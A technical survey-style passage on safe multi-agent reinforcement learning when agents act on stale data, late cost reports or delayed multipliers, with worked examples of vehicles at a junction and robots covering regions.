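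Simultaneous updates can also cause real violations. Suppose that a crash costs 100, the limit on expected cost is 25, and vehicles A and B crash whenever both pull out. Each pulls out with probability 0.4, so the expected cost is 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16. Each vehicle correctly calculates that if it raises its own probability to 0.6 and the other stays at 0.4, the expected cost will be 24. If both raise their probabilities to 0.6, the expected cost is 36, which exceeds the limit. MACPO's lemma does not cover shared costs like this one, and a valid surrogate cost would require the other vehicle's new policy, which neither vehicle has.

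### How missed updates add up

The penalty for missed updates can grow faster than their number. Showing this takes a measure of distance that adds up along a path, and KL divergence does not qualify because it has no triangle inequality: the divergence between two policies can exceed the sum of the divergences of the steps between them. *Total variation* does have one. In a given state it is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi, \bar\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \bar\pi(a \mid s)| .$$

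Suppose B raises its braking probability from 0.50 to 0.70 in four steps of 0.05. The KL divergences of the four steps add up to 0.021, but the divergence between the first policy and the last is 0.087. The total variation is 0.05 for each step and 0.20 between the first policy and the last, which equals the sum of the four steps.

In their proof of the cost bound, Gu and colleagues use total variation first and replace it with KL divergence afterwards. The earlier form is

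$$J_j^i(\bar\pi) \le J_j^i(\pi) + L_{j,\pi}^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu_j^i\,\alpha^2, \qquad \alpha = \max_s D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\bigr).$$

Now suppose that an agent's information dates from the joint policy $\pi_0$, and that the team has since moved through $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, changing by at most $\alpha$ in any state each time. The agent's policy staleness is $m$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_m$ is at most $m\alpha$, so the penalty is at most

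$$\nu_j^i\,(m\alpha)^2 = m^2\,\nu_j^i\,\alpha^2 .$$

With four updates ($m = 4$), the penalty can be up to 16 times that of a single update. If one teammate makes four updates with a penalty of 0.3 each, the allowance rises to 4.8, whereas adding the four penalties would give 1.2. If all five agents make four such updates, the allowance rises from 1.5 for one update each to 24, almost all of the cost limit.

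The factor $m^2$ is an upper bound, reached when every step goes in the same direction, which is plausible while the agent is steadily improving. If the steps cancel out, there is no distance to allow for, and if their directions are unrelated, the penalty typically grows roughly in proportion to $m$. An agent that measures its cost again after every update needs an allowance for only one step at a time.

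### Old data, old policies and fast learners

Agents can fall out of step because their data are old, because they have old versions of their teammates' policies, or because some learn faster than others, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

*Old data* come from a joint policy that the team no longer uses. An agent that knows everyone's current policy can still learn from them through *importance sampling*, the reweighting by probability ratios that MACPO applies within an iteration. The results get noisier as the current policies move away from the old ones. Suppose five agents all start with a braking probability of 0.50 and raise it by 0.05 at every update. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 1,000 old records are worth about 951 fresh ones after one update, 476 after four and 84 after eight. Xiong and Singh (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication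 constraints*, identify this instability as a central obstacle when agents communicate rarely. Reweighting also corrects only the actions, and the records still describe the states that the old policies visited, so the penalty has to cover all the missed updates.

*Outdated knowledge of teammates' policies* can cause harm even when the agents take turns updating. Suppose A updates first and raises its probability of pulling out from 0.4 to 0.6, but its message to B is late. B still assumes 0.4, raises its own probability to 0.6 and expects a cost of 24. The actual cost is 36, the same as if the two had updated simultaneously. With A's new parameters, B could have avoided the mistake by reweighting the data it already had, without running new episodes.

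A fast learner creates a problem even if messages arrive instantly. If A updates every thousand episodes and B every ten thousand, as in the earlier example, the penalty for A's changes between B's updates can be up to 100 times the penalty for one step.

If A starts at 0.4 and adds 0.05 at each update, while B stays at 0.4, each update adds 2 to the expected cost. A can stay within the limit of 25 by measuring the cost before every update and stopping in time. But if A goes as far as it safely can, to 0.625, B has no slack left when its turn comes. MACPO's random order gives every agent a chance to go first, and unequal update rates take that chance away. If A instead relies on the slack of 9 that existed when B last updated, it accepts every step because each adds only 2, and after ten steps the cost is 36, well over the limit.

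### Remedies and their cost in learning speed

In **turn-taking**, one agent updates while the others hold their policies fixed, and the team gathers new data before the next turn. In the five-agent example, the bound is 24 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 25, and the next agent starts from a newly measured cost. This is stricter than MACPO, which uses one batch for the whole sequence of updates. With turn-taking, five agents need five batches to update once each, and every turn has to wait for the slowest message.

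Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that agents in a potential game can learn safely by changing their policies one at a time. In such a game, when one agent changes its policy, a single function shared by all agents changes by the same amount as that agent's expected reward. Teams with a shared reward are a special case. In each round, every agent works out its best safe policy against the others' current policies, but only the agent with the largest improvement adopts its new policy. If the team starts from a safe joint policy, every later one is safe too, and the process ends close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain much from a safe change of its own.

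With five agents, this method discards four of the five policies computed in each round. It also needs a lot of data when the agents do not know the environment. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the agents can query a simulator, and as $1/\varepsilon^5$ if they must explore safely without one. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by 8 with a simulator and by 32 without one. The proof covers problems small enough to write out as a table of states and actions.

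Independent learning would avoid the waiting. According to Alatur and colleagues, agents that each improve only their own objective provably reach a Nash equilibrium in potential games without constraints. Such methods are hard to apply when joint behaviour is constrained, because the agents may have to coordinate to satisfy the constraints, at least during learning. Lagrange multipliers don't always solve this problem, because the best joint behaviour may need shared randomness. Alatur and colleagues give a game in which the usual theory behind the multipliers fails, and show that they can lead to unsafe policies. If A and B use one coin toss to decide who goes, each pulls out half the time and they never crash. If each tosses its own coin, both pull out and crash a quarter of the time.

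**Pre-allocated step budgets.** The agents can instead divide the slack before they update. Suppose that each agent $i$ has one cost, with limit $c^i$. The team gives each agent $h$ a KL budget $b^h$, and allows agent $i$'s surrogate cost to rise by at most $\ell^i$. Where MACPO's lemma applies, every cost stays within its limit if

$$\ell^i + \nu^i \sum_{h=1}^{n} b^h \le c^i - J^i(\pi_k) \quad \text{for every agent } i .$$

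In the five-agent example, the slack is 1. If each KL penalty is at most 0.1, the penalties add up to at most 0.5, so the agent can let its surrogate cost rise by 0.5. All five agents can then update at once without exchanging messages, but their steps are smaller. Cutting the KL penalty from 0.3 to 0.1 shrinks the changes in action probabilities to about 58% of their former size. Any slack an agent leaves unused is also lost, whereas in MACPO's sequence later agents can use it.

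An agent's budget for policy change has to cover the whole period until the agents next agree on a starting point. A fast learner can use extra updates to refine its policy during that period, but the total change from the starting point must stay within the budget. The agent has both its starting and current policies, so it can measure this change directly and does not need the worst-case factor $m^2$. Its surrogate cost, measured from the same starting point, must also stay within its allowance.

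**Smaller trust regions** are the remedy that needs the least coordination. To offset $m$ missed updates, each agent divides its change in total variation by $m$, which means dividing its KL step by about $m^2$. With $m = 4$, B would raise its braking probability from 0.50 to 0.5125 instead of 0.55, and would need four updates to reach 0.55. The agents have to know the largest possible staleness in advance, so no fixed reduction is enough if a teammate can lose contact indefinitely. Smaller steps also cannot correct an expected cost that is already out of date.

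A smaller trust region may reduce drift without restoring the certificate. The KL threshold in MACPO's robot experiments was about 257 times too large to certify an update with a slack of 1, and dividing it by 16 would still leave it about 16 times too large.

**Version checks.** Each agent labels its data and parameters with a version number and does not update while the staleness exceeds a cap $K$. The cap supplies the maximum that the $m^2$ bound needs, but agents must wait for slow teammates. In the example with A and B, a cap of four would let A make four updates in every ten thousand episodes instead of ten, and A would stop learning if B went offline. Because a version number does not show how large each update was, agents could also send the total variation.

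**Discarding old data.** An agent can keep only the records that the current joint policy produced. Suppose five agents each update every 1,000 episodes, at evenly spaced times. The joint policy then changes every 200 episodes, so each agent can use only the last 200 of the 1,000 episodes since its own last update. The sampling error in its cost estimate is about 2.2 times as large as it would be with all 1,000, and a cautious agent would need a wider safety margin to compensate. Discarding old data does not update an agent's knowledge of its teammates' policies or stop a fast learner from using up the slack.

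Developers of language models face similar choices when they train a single model on responses from its earlier versions. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several versions at once and caps their staleness at $K$ updates. In its logs, waiting for the longest response wasted 75% to 89% of generation time, while dropping long responses would have removed some of the most informative ones. The staleness penalty in its bound grows in proportion to $K$ if another factor stays fixed, but that factor can also grow with $K$, which makes the penalty quadratic again. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares lags of one and eight updates. At a lag of eight, two standard methods collapsed after 429 and 424 training steps. A *staleness-adaptive trust region*, which narrows the clipping range for roughly the tenth of tokens whose probabilities have shifted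 most, avoided the collapse, as did several other stabilising techniques. It does not strictly limit policy change, because it acts only on sampled tokens. These results support capping staleness and taking more care with the oldest data, but they provide little evidence about safety in a team. The trainer controls the only policy that is learning and has no cost limit, whereas a teammate's update changes the environment that the other agents face.

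### What existing proofs cover

Dal Fabbro, Adibi and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Multi-Agent TD Learning*, prove a result for one part of the problem, which is estimating the value of a fixed policy. In their algorithm, AsyncMATD, $N$ agents follow the same policy in separate copies of one environment. Each compares its current estimate of future reward with what it observes at the next step, and sends a correction to a central server. The corrections arrive up to $\tau_{\max}$ iterations late. With a suitable step size and enough iterations, the expected squared error after $T$ iterations is at most of the order of

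$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(\tau + \tau_{\max})^2 \log(NT)}{\omega^2 (1-\gamma)^2\, N T} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, $\omega$ depends on how the algorithm represents states, and $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the environment. Ignoring the logarithm, $N$ agents need $1/N$ as many iterations as one agent, even with delays. A delay increases the error bound by a larger factor when the mixing time is short. For example, a maximum delay of 10 raises the bound by about 23% if $\tau$ is 90 but quadruples it if $\tau$ is 10.

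AsyncMATD's mathematics would also work with a bounded cost in place of the reward, so a team could use late messages to estimate the expected cost of a fixed policy, which is one of the quantities MACPO needs. But AsyncMATD's agents don't affect one another, never change their policy and have no cost limit, so the result cannot show that a policy update is safe.

Xiong and Singh do let the policies change. Their agents can read shared data only during communication rounds, and they need fewer rounds by predicting their future policies. The agents use their latest gradient estimates to project a series of policies, collect samples under each one, and share all the samples in a single round. At each later stage of learning, they reweight the samples collected under the policy predicted for that stage, which should be closer to the current policy than the last shared policy would be.

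In potential games, this method comes within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3/4}$ rounds, while an earlier method in the paper's comparison needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of rounds by about 5.6, against 1,000 for the earlier method. The method optimizes only reward. If cost limits were added, each predicted policy would have to be safe before anyone had measured its cost, because the agents run the predicted policies to collect samples.

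*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) proves safety only in the limit. Its method trains one controller against a hostile disturbance. The method learns two tables of values, one estimating how safe the current policy is and the other combining safety with reward. It learns the safety table faster so that the safety estimates can keep up with the changing policy. Under the paper's assumptions, solutions to the idealised equations that describe long-run learning stay in the set of safe policies once they are inside it, and the final policy avoids forbidden states at all times. Actual updates contain sampling noise, so the proof does not guarantee that every policy along the way is safe.

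In the main analysis, the learner updates every table entry at each iteration. An appendix discusses an asynchronous extension, where "asynchronous" means that entries within one learner change at different times, not that several agents are out of step. The strict guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the tables, although the trained controllers had an average cost of at most 0.03 across 11 simulated tasks.

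Vehicles that learn on the road need to be safe at every learning iteration. Alatur and colleagues prove this for expected costs, but only when agents update their policies one at a time.

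## When cost reports and multipliers arrive late

A Lagrange multiplier adjusts to a policy's cost only after the agents have run the policy and measured that cost, so safety depends on how quickly the agents then correct any excess over the limit. If the cost report or the new multiplier arrives late, the agents may correct an excess that no longer exists, and the cost can swing further and further from the limit.

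### The loop with a delay

Let $e(k)$ be the excess cost in round $k$, meaning the expected cost minus its limit. In each round the agents run one batch of episodes and then update the multiplier and their policies. If the cost report takes $d$ rounds to arrive, the multiplier update with step size $\eta$ is

$$\lambda(k+1) = \max\{0,\; \lambda(k) + \eta\, e(k-d)\}.$$

A delay in sending the new multiplier back to the agents affects the cost in the same way as a late cost report, and the two delays add. A report that is one round late and a multiplier that is two rounds late therefore have the same effect as a delay of $d = 3$ rounds.

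Suppose that each extra unit of the multiplier lowers the expected cost by $s$, and that the cost exactly meets its limit when the multiplier is $\lambda^*$. Then $e(k) = -s\,(\lambda(k) - \lambda^*)$. As long as the multiplier stays positive, substituting this into the update gives

$$e(k+1) = e(k) - \beta\, e(k-d), \qquad \beta = \eta s .$$

The number $\beta$ is the fraction of a reported excess that one update removes. For vehicles A and B at the junction, let the expected cost be $85 - 20\lambda$ and the limit 25, so that $s = 20$ and $\lambda^* = 3$. With $\eta = 0.04$, $\beta$ is 0.8. If the multiplier has been at 2.5 for some time, the expected cost is 35, which exceeds the limit by 10. The next update raises the multiplier to 2.9, which reduces the excess to 2.

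Without delay, the following update removes 80% of the remaining 2. With a delay of one round, it still uses the report of 10 and removes another 8, which takes the cost to 6 below the limit. Longer delays repeat the mistake more often:

| Delay | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=0$ | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $d=1$ | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
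| $d=2$ | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | 0.4 | 21.5 | −6.3 |
| $d=3$ | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −22 | −18.8 | 10 | 50 |

The swings shrink when the delay is one round ($d=1$) and grow when it is two or three. At $d=3$, the expected cost in round 11 is 75, three times the limit.

### How large a step the delay allows

To find where the swings stop shrinking, try solutions of the form $e(k) = z^k$. They satisfy the recurrence if

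$$z^{d+1} - z^d + \beta = 0 .$$

The excess dies out if every root $z$ of this equation is smaller than 1 in absolute value. This is true for small positive $\beta$, and it first fails when a root reaches the unit circle. Setting $z = e^{i\varphi}$ gives

$$\beta = e^{id\varphi}\,(1 - e^{i\varphi}) = 2\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\varphi}{2}\right) e^{\,i\left[(d+\frac12)\varphi - \frac{\pi}{2}\right]} .$$

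Since $\beta$ is a positive real number, the exponent must be zero at the first crossing, so $\varphi = \pi/(2d+1)$. The loop is therefore stable exactly when

$$0 < \beta < 2\cos\!\left(\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}\right).$$

*IGT-OMD* (2026), a paper on learning from delayed feedback, has the same recurrence and the same equation for $z$. It uses a stricter condition, $\beta \le 1/(2d)$, which is sufficient but not necessary for stability.

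The cost can overshoot its limit even when the system is stable. Starting from a constant excess over the limit, the cost approaches it without crossing if $\beta$ is at most $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$ (or 1 when there is no delay).

| Delay $d$ | Upper limit on $\beta$ for stability | Largest $\beta$ without overshoot | Length of one swing at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 rounds |
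| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 rounds |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.105 | 14 rounds |

A smaller step avoids the swings but leaves the agents over their limit for longer. At $d=3$ and $\beta = 0.105$, the excess of 10 takes ten rounds to fall below 2, and the total excess from round 0 onwards is about 65. Without delay, the excess falls to 2 in one round at $\beta = 0.8$, and the total is 12.5.

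Some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) studies gradient descent on quadratic functions, where the errors follow the same kind of recurrence. If the step size is inversely proportional to the delay, the number of iterations grows linearly with the delay. The paper proves that a large family of gradient methods cannot avoid this linear growth.

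These limits come from a simplified model in which policies respond fully to a new multiplier within one round and the multiplier stays positive. A neural network may need many updates to respond, and this lag adds to the communication delay. The multiplier can also reach zero and stop there after a long period below the cost limit. This prevents the swings from growing without end but can leave the agents with no penalty just as costs start to rise. The model is also linear with a fixed $s$, but in practice $s$ changes as the policies learn, so a step size that was stable early in training can become unstable later.

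### What a bounded multiplier guarantees

Even a badly tuned loop can meet its limit on average. Because of the floor at zero, $\lambda(k+1)$ is always at least $\lambda(k) + \eta\, e(k-d)$. Adding this up over $K$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} e(k-d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda(K) - \lambda(0)}{\eta K} .$$

If the multiplier never exceeds some fixed value, the right side either shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows or is already negative, so the long-run average excess is at most zero. A fixed delay only shifts the sum by $d$ rounds. The argument does not assume linearity or that the policy responds instantly.

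The guarantee limits the average cost but barely constrains the cost in any one round. With $d=1$ and $\beta = 1$, exactly at the stability limit, the two vehicles' expected cost repeats the sequence 35, 25, 15, 15, 25, 35 forever. The average is 25, as required, but the policies exceed the cost limit by 10 in a third of the rounds. The multiplier stays between 2.5 and 3.5 throughout, so a bounded multiplier does not mean that the swings in cost are shrinking.

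The multiplier also has to stay bounded without an artificial cap. If the designers cap it at 2.5, the vehicles' expected cost stays at 35 permanently. The multiplier must carry over between rounds too, unlike in MAPPO-Lagrangian, which resets each agent's multipliers to zero on that agent's turn.

Even meeting the limit in every round would give only expected-cost safety. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022) changes the penalty to make the guarantee more useful. In one version, the cost is 1 when a danger measure exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the limit is 0.01, a policy that meets it keeps the measure at or below the threshold at least 99% of the time, with early steps counting more than late ones. A second version limits the average severity of the worst outcomes. Both versions adjust the multiplier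 by feedback, so a late report can still cause violations during learning.

Tabas and colleagues also describe a delay inside the learner. The agents maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, so every change in $\lambda$ makes their estimates of future value out of date. If the expected future cost in some state is 35 and $\lambda$ rises from 2.5 to 2.9, the old estimate of the combined value is wrong by $0.4 \times 35 = 14$. For a fixed policy, the combined value is linear in $\lambda$, so the agents can learn the reward and cost parts separately and combine them using the latest multiplier. Tabas and colleagues found in simulations that value estimates using this structure sped up convergence to a safe joint policy.

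### Damping the swings with PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified the standard multiplier update as integral control, in which the correction is a running total of past errors. The multiplier rises as long as the cost exceeds its limit, so it peaks only when the cost has returned to the limit. If the policy responds gradually, the cost then falls well below the limit. In their experiments with a single learner, cost and multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart.

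Their remedy adds two terms to the running total $I$:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl\{0,\; K_P\, e + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\, J - J_{\text{prev}})\bigr\}.$$

Here $J$ is the latest cost and $J_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous one. The *proportional* term $K_P\, e$ depends on the current excess, so it falls as soon as the cost does, which damps the swings. The *derivative* term is positive when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under its limit, and zero otherwise. The running total is still needed because without it the cost could settle above its limit. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method.

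Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. With a 12-joint robot and cost limits from 50 to 200, the ordinary multiplier made the cost swing repeatedly. Adding the proportional term removed most of these swings while keeping the reward high. A larger $K_I$ also reduced the swings, but it made the multiplier move between extremes and lowered the reward. Across four tasks, proportional control reduced the total violation during training for every $K_I$ below 0.1. In one of the harder tasks, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

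Those swings occurred with current cost reports, because the policies took time to respond. If the reports are late, the added terms also respond to old information. For example, if the cost rises and falls in a six-round cycle and reports are three rounds old, the latest report shows a rising cost when the true cost is falling. A derivative term would then raise the penalty at the wrong time.

The local model gives a rough idea of the effect. Let $p = sK_P$ be the strength of the proportional term, and fix $\beta = 0.8$ for the integral term. Without delay, the loop is stable for $p$ up to 0.6. With a one-round delay, stability requires $\beta < 1 - p^2$, so $p$ must stay below about 0.45. With a two-round delay, no value of $p$ makes the loop stable at $\beta = 0.8$, because the best choice raises the limit on $\beta$ only from 0.618 to 0.631. A proportional term can help more when the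 policy responds slowly, because it can then damp that second source of lag, but a PID controller still needs smaller steps under a long delay.

### Local multipliers and averaging between neighbours

If all agents share a single multiplier, a coordinator must collect every cost report and send the updated multiplier to all of them. Distributed methods give each agent its own copies of the multipliers, which it updates from local costs and its neighbours' messages. Researchers have bounded the errors in these copies at every update, but their guarantees about cost cover only long-run averages or the limit of training.

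Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, study teams whose *average* cost must stay below a limit $b$. Agent $n$ first takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' multipliers, then adjusts the result using an estimate $\hat G_n$ of its own cost:

$$\lambda_n \leftarrow P_\Lambda\Bigl[\sum_{m} \xi_{nm}\lambda_m + \gamma\,(\hat G_n - b)\Bigr].$$

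The weights $\xi_{nm}$ add up to 1 for each receiver and for each sender, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $P_\Lambda$ keeps the result within an allowed range $\Lambda$. Suppose A has a multiplier of 2 and is 10 over the limit, while B has a multiplier of 4 and is 10 under it. Equal weights bring both multipliers to 3, and a step size of 0.04 then moves A's to 3.4 and B's to 2.6. Their mean is still 3. A central controller would also have chosen 3, because the team's average cost is exactly at its limit.

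With a constant step size, A and B would reopen this gap of 0.8 in every round. Kahe and Kebriaei shrink the step size towards zero and prove that the disagreement disappears with probability one. The proof requires the multipliers to change more slowly than the policies, and the policies more slowly than the value estimates. It also assumes that agents observe the full state and each other's actions, and that the network mixes information well enough on average. If the common multiplier settles strictly inside $\Lambda$, the final policy meets every constraint, but if it settles at the top of the range, the cost may still be too high. The result does not limit the cost of the policies that the agents run before convergence.

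Dai and colleagues study agents that each have their own cost limit and a policy that depends on nearby agents' states and policy parameters. Each agent updates its multiplier from its own costs without communication, but the new value can reach other agents late. If agent B exceeds its limit and raises its multiplier, agent A continues to give too little weight to harm to B until it receives the new value.

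To spread updates, each agent repeatedly averages its estimates with those of its neighbours and adds any change it has received directly from the multiplier's owner. The links may vary, as long as those that appear within each fixed number of rounds together connect every agent to every other. The multiplier steps shrink in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the round, and the policy steps in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Dai and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every agent's estimates converge to the true multipliers and policy parameters. Shrinking steps help because the true values change less and less while a message is in transit, but they also make the agents slow to respond if the environment changes late in training.

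Accurate multipliers do not guarantee safe policies, and Dai and colleagues state that their convergence theorem does not establish that the final policy meets its limits. They tested whether it does in a simulated radio network, where 25 transmitters shared 16 access points and each had a limited budget of transmissions. The links for sharing parameters formed a one-way ring, with half of them active at a time, so information from one agent took at least 24 rounds to reach the last. Over 16 random seeds, all the methods began over budget. Dai and colleagues' method got back within budget before MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier distributed method, finished with the largest safety margin, and earned the highest return. In this test, their method was safe by the end of training, but the agents ran unsafe policies before then.

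### Multipliers over a network with random links

Multipliers can also guide agents after training, in which case late reports immediately affect what the agents do. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) studies a team of robots monitoring several regions, each of which must have a robot present for a set fraction of the time. A shortfall in coverage counts as excess cost. There are more regions than robots, so the robots have to move between regions.

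In this problem, a multiplier that converges is not useful. Suppose one robot must divide its time between two regions. The optimal multipliers give the regions equal weight, so staying in one forever scores as well as alternating, even though it leaves the other empty. Agorio and colleagues therefore let the multipliers keep cycling. They train policies that take the multipliers as an input, and during operation a neglected region's multiplier rises until a robot goes there.

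The robots share only single-bit reports that a region was occupied at a certain step, and pass them on whenever a link is available. Every $T$ steps, each robot updates its own copy of the multipliers:

$$\lambda^n \leftarrow \max\Bigl\{0,\; (1-\alpha)\,\lambda^n + \frac{\eta}{T}\sum_{\tau}\,(c - R_\tau^n)\Bigr\},$$

where $c$ lists the required fractions, and $R_\tau^n$ records which regions robot $n$ knows were occupied at step $\tau$. The factor $1-\alpha$ makes old errors fade. In the model, each link works with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the others, so a report waits $1/p$ steps on average at each link. If the two most distant robots are $D$ links apart (the network's *diameter*), a report takes up to $D/p$ steps on average to reach everyone.

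Reports that miss the end of the interval never count. On average, each interval therefore loses at most about $D/p$ steps of reports, which shifts a multiplier by at most $\eta D/(Tp)$. Adding up the fading errors from earlier intervals gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\lambda^n - \lambda\bigr\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\eta D}{\alpha T p},$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier vector that a robot with all the reports would compute, and the left side is the expected error in the worst entry. Since $D/(Tp)$ is the average travel time measured in update intervals, the bound is that delay multiplied by $\eta/\alpha$.

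The experiments used $\eta = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. If $D$ were 3 and $p$ were 0.5, the bound would be 3. For comparison, the multiplier of a region that needs coverage 60% of the time can reach 30 if no robot ever visits. Halving the link probability or doubling the diameter raises the bound from 3 to 6. Doubling the update interval lowers it from 3 to 1.5, but the robots then respond half as often. A missing report can only make a region look emptier than it was, so these errors push multipliers up and draw robots to regions that others have already covered.

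The bound on multiplier error holds in expectation at every update. For coverage, the theorem guarantees with probability one that the long-run fraction of time each region is occupied is at least its requirement minus $\sqrt{\alpha M}$, where $M$ is the number of regions. It assumes that robots can stay in a region, that the trained policies are close enough to the best ones, and that small multiplier errors cause only small changes in coverage. It also requires $\alpha$ to be at least some multiple of $\eta D/(Tp)$, so unreliable links require a larger $\alpha$, which weakens the guarantee.

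With six regions and $\alpha = 0.01$, the allowance is about 0.24, so the theorem guarantees nothing for regions that need coverage 10% or 20% of the time. The robots did much better in simulation, where five of them watched six regions with requirements from 10% to 60% and met every requirement in all five runs of 40,000 steps. They could communicate along a clear line of sight or within 5 metres through a wall, so the links did not follow the random model exactly. When Agorio and colleagues varied the through-wall range from 1 to 6 metres, the robots missed at least one requirement at short ranges and met them all only above 4 metres. Even when the robots met every requirement, a region could stay empty for a long time, provided they made up for it later.

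### Communicating less on purpose

Some designers accept old information to save bandwidth. In *Multiagent Safe Reinforcement Learning by Decentralized Event-Triggered Min-Max Optimization* (Otani, Hayashi and Inuiguchi, 2026), each agent sends its policy parameters and multipliers only when one of them has changed by more than a threshold since the last message. This controls the error more directly than a fixed schedule does. An agent that hears nothing knows that its neighbour's values are still within the threshold of the last ones received, but only if the link is reliable, because a lost message looks the same as no message.

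The analysis assumes reliable links and thresholds that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. It bounds how far each agent's estimates can be from the team average at every round. A separate bound, averaged over training, measures how close the policies are to a local optimum, but it includes terms that do not shrink with time. One is inversely proportional to the multiplier's step size, so it is very large at the experiment's step size of 0.001. Neither bound ensures that any particular policy meets its cost limit.

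In the experiment, three agents crossed a 4-by-4 grid with a cliff along one edge. The threshold at round $t$ was $50/\sqrt{t}$, which falls too slowly to meet the assumption because the sum of the thresholds, roughly $100\sqrt{t}$, grows without bound. The agents sent over 60% fewer messages than with an exchange in every round, and the loss still fell steadily. The reported agent's cost settled at its limit of 6, on a longer route away from the cliff. This is weak evidence that the method reduces violations, because without the constraint the agent took the risky route at a cost of 4, which also meets the limit.

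Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks*, reduce communication between agents that are wireless devices. Each device can process a task itself, wait, or send it to a shared server, which slows down if too many devices use it at once. Each device trains its own policy and multiplier against a limit on how often it may use the server, so it doesn't send cost reports over the network. The devices share only the list of limits, which they revise far less often than they update their policies.

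While the limits are fixed, a device estimates congestion from the other devices' limits, not their actual use. The estimate is correct on average if congestion grows linearly with the number of users and every device uses its full allowance. Otherwise, the error can be large. Suppose ten devices each use the server 20% of the time, independently, and the penalty is the square of the number of other users. The estimated penalty for a device using the server is then $1.8^2 = 3.24$, but the true average is 4.68.

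The method works on three timescales, with policies changing fastest, then multipliers, then the shared limits. Fox and colleagues prove that the limits converge to a local optimum under standard conditions on step sizes. They accept temporary violations because their constraints protect efficiency, and a brief excess causes no physical harm. In small simulations, the devices began with limits of zero and revised them five times. Averaged over 15 environments, they earned more reward than independent learners at every team size, and their use of the server rose gradually to a stable level, while the independent learners overused it. The paper reports how often devices used the server, but not how often they exceeded their limits.

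Rarely updated limits are safe only if all devices switch to the new ones together, as they do in this method. Fox and colleagues leave unsynchronised updates to future work. Suppose an update cuts A's maximum share of server time from 40% to 20% and raises B's from 20% to 40%. If A misses the message, their combined use can reach 80% instead of the planned 60%, even though each device obeys the limit it has. B could prevent this by waiting for A to confirm its lower limit before using the extra allowance.

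## When a trained policy acts on old messages

A policy can meet its cost limit in training and exceed it in deployment, even if its parameters stay the same. The policy chooses actions based on its inputs, and a slower channel makes those inputs more out of date. Expected cost depends on both the policy and the channel, so a cost measured with instant messages does not apply when messages arrive late.

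### The doorway example

Suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway it cannot see. A sensor sends it the doorway's status, free or occupied, which flips with probability 0.05 at each step. The robot enters whenever the latest message is "free" and incurs a cost of 1 if the doorway is in fact occupied. With instant messages, it never incurs a cost.

Now let the messages arrive $d$ steps late, and let $p_d$ be the chance that the doorway is occupied when the robot acts on a "free" message. After one more step of delay, the doorway is occupied if it was already occupied and did not flip, or if it was free and did:

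$$p_{d+1} = 0.95\,p_d + 0.05\,(1-p_d) = 0.05 + 0.9\,p_d .$$

Starting from $p_0 = 0$, this gives $p_d = (1 - 0.9^d)/2$.

Let the limit be an average cost of 0.1 per opportunity, where an opportunity is any step at which the latest message is "free". The unchanged policy enters at every opportunity, so its average cost is $p_d$, which is within the limit for delays of one or two steps but not for three. To stay within the limit at longer delays, the robot must enter with probability at most $0.1/p_d$.

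| Age of message | Chance that the doorway is occupied | Largest share of opportunities the robot can take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.05 | 100% |
| 2 steps | 0.095 | 100% |
| 3 steps | 0.136 | 74% |
| 5 steps | 0.205 | 49% |
| 10 steps | 0.326 | 31% |

If every entry earns the same reward, the robot loses 26% of its reward with a three-step delay and 51% with a five-step delay. Better training cannot recover this loss because the flips are random and each status depends only on the one before, so earlier messages add no information to the latest one.

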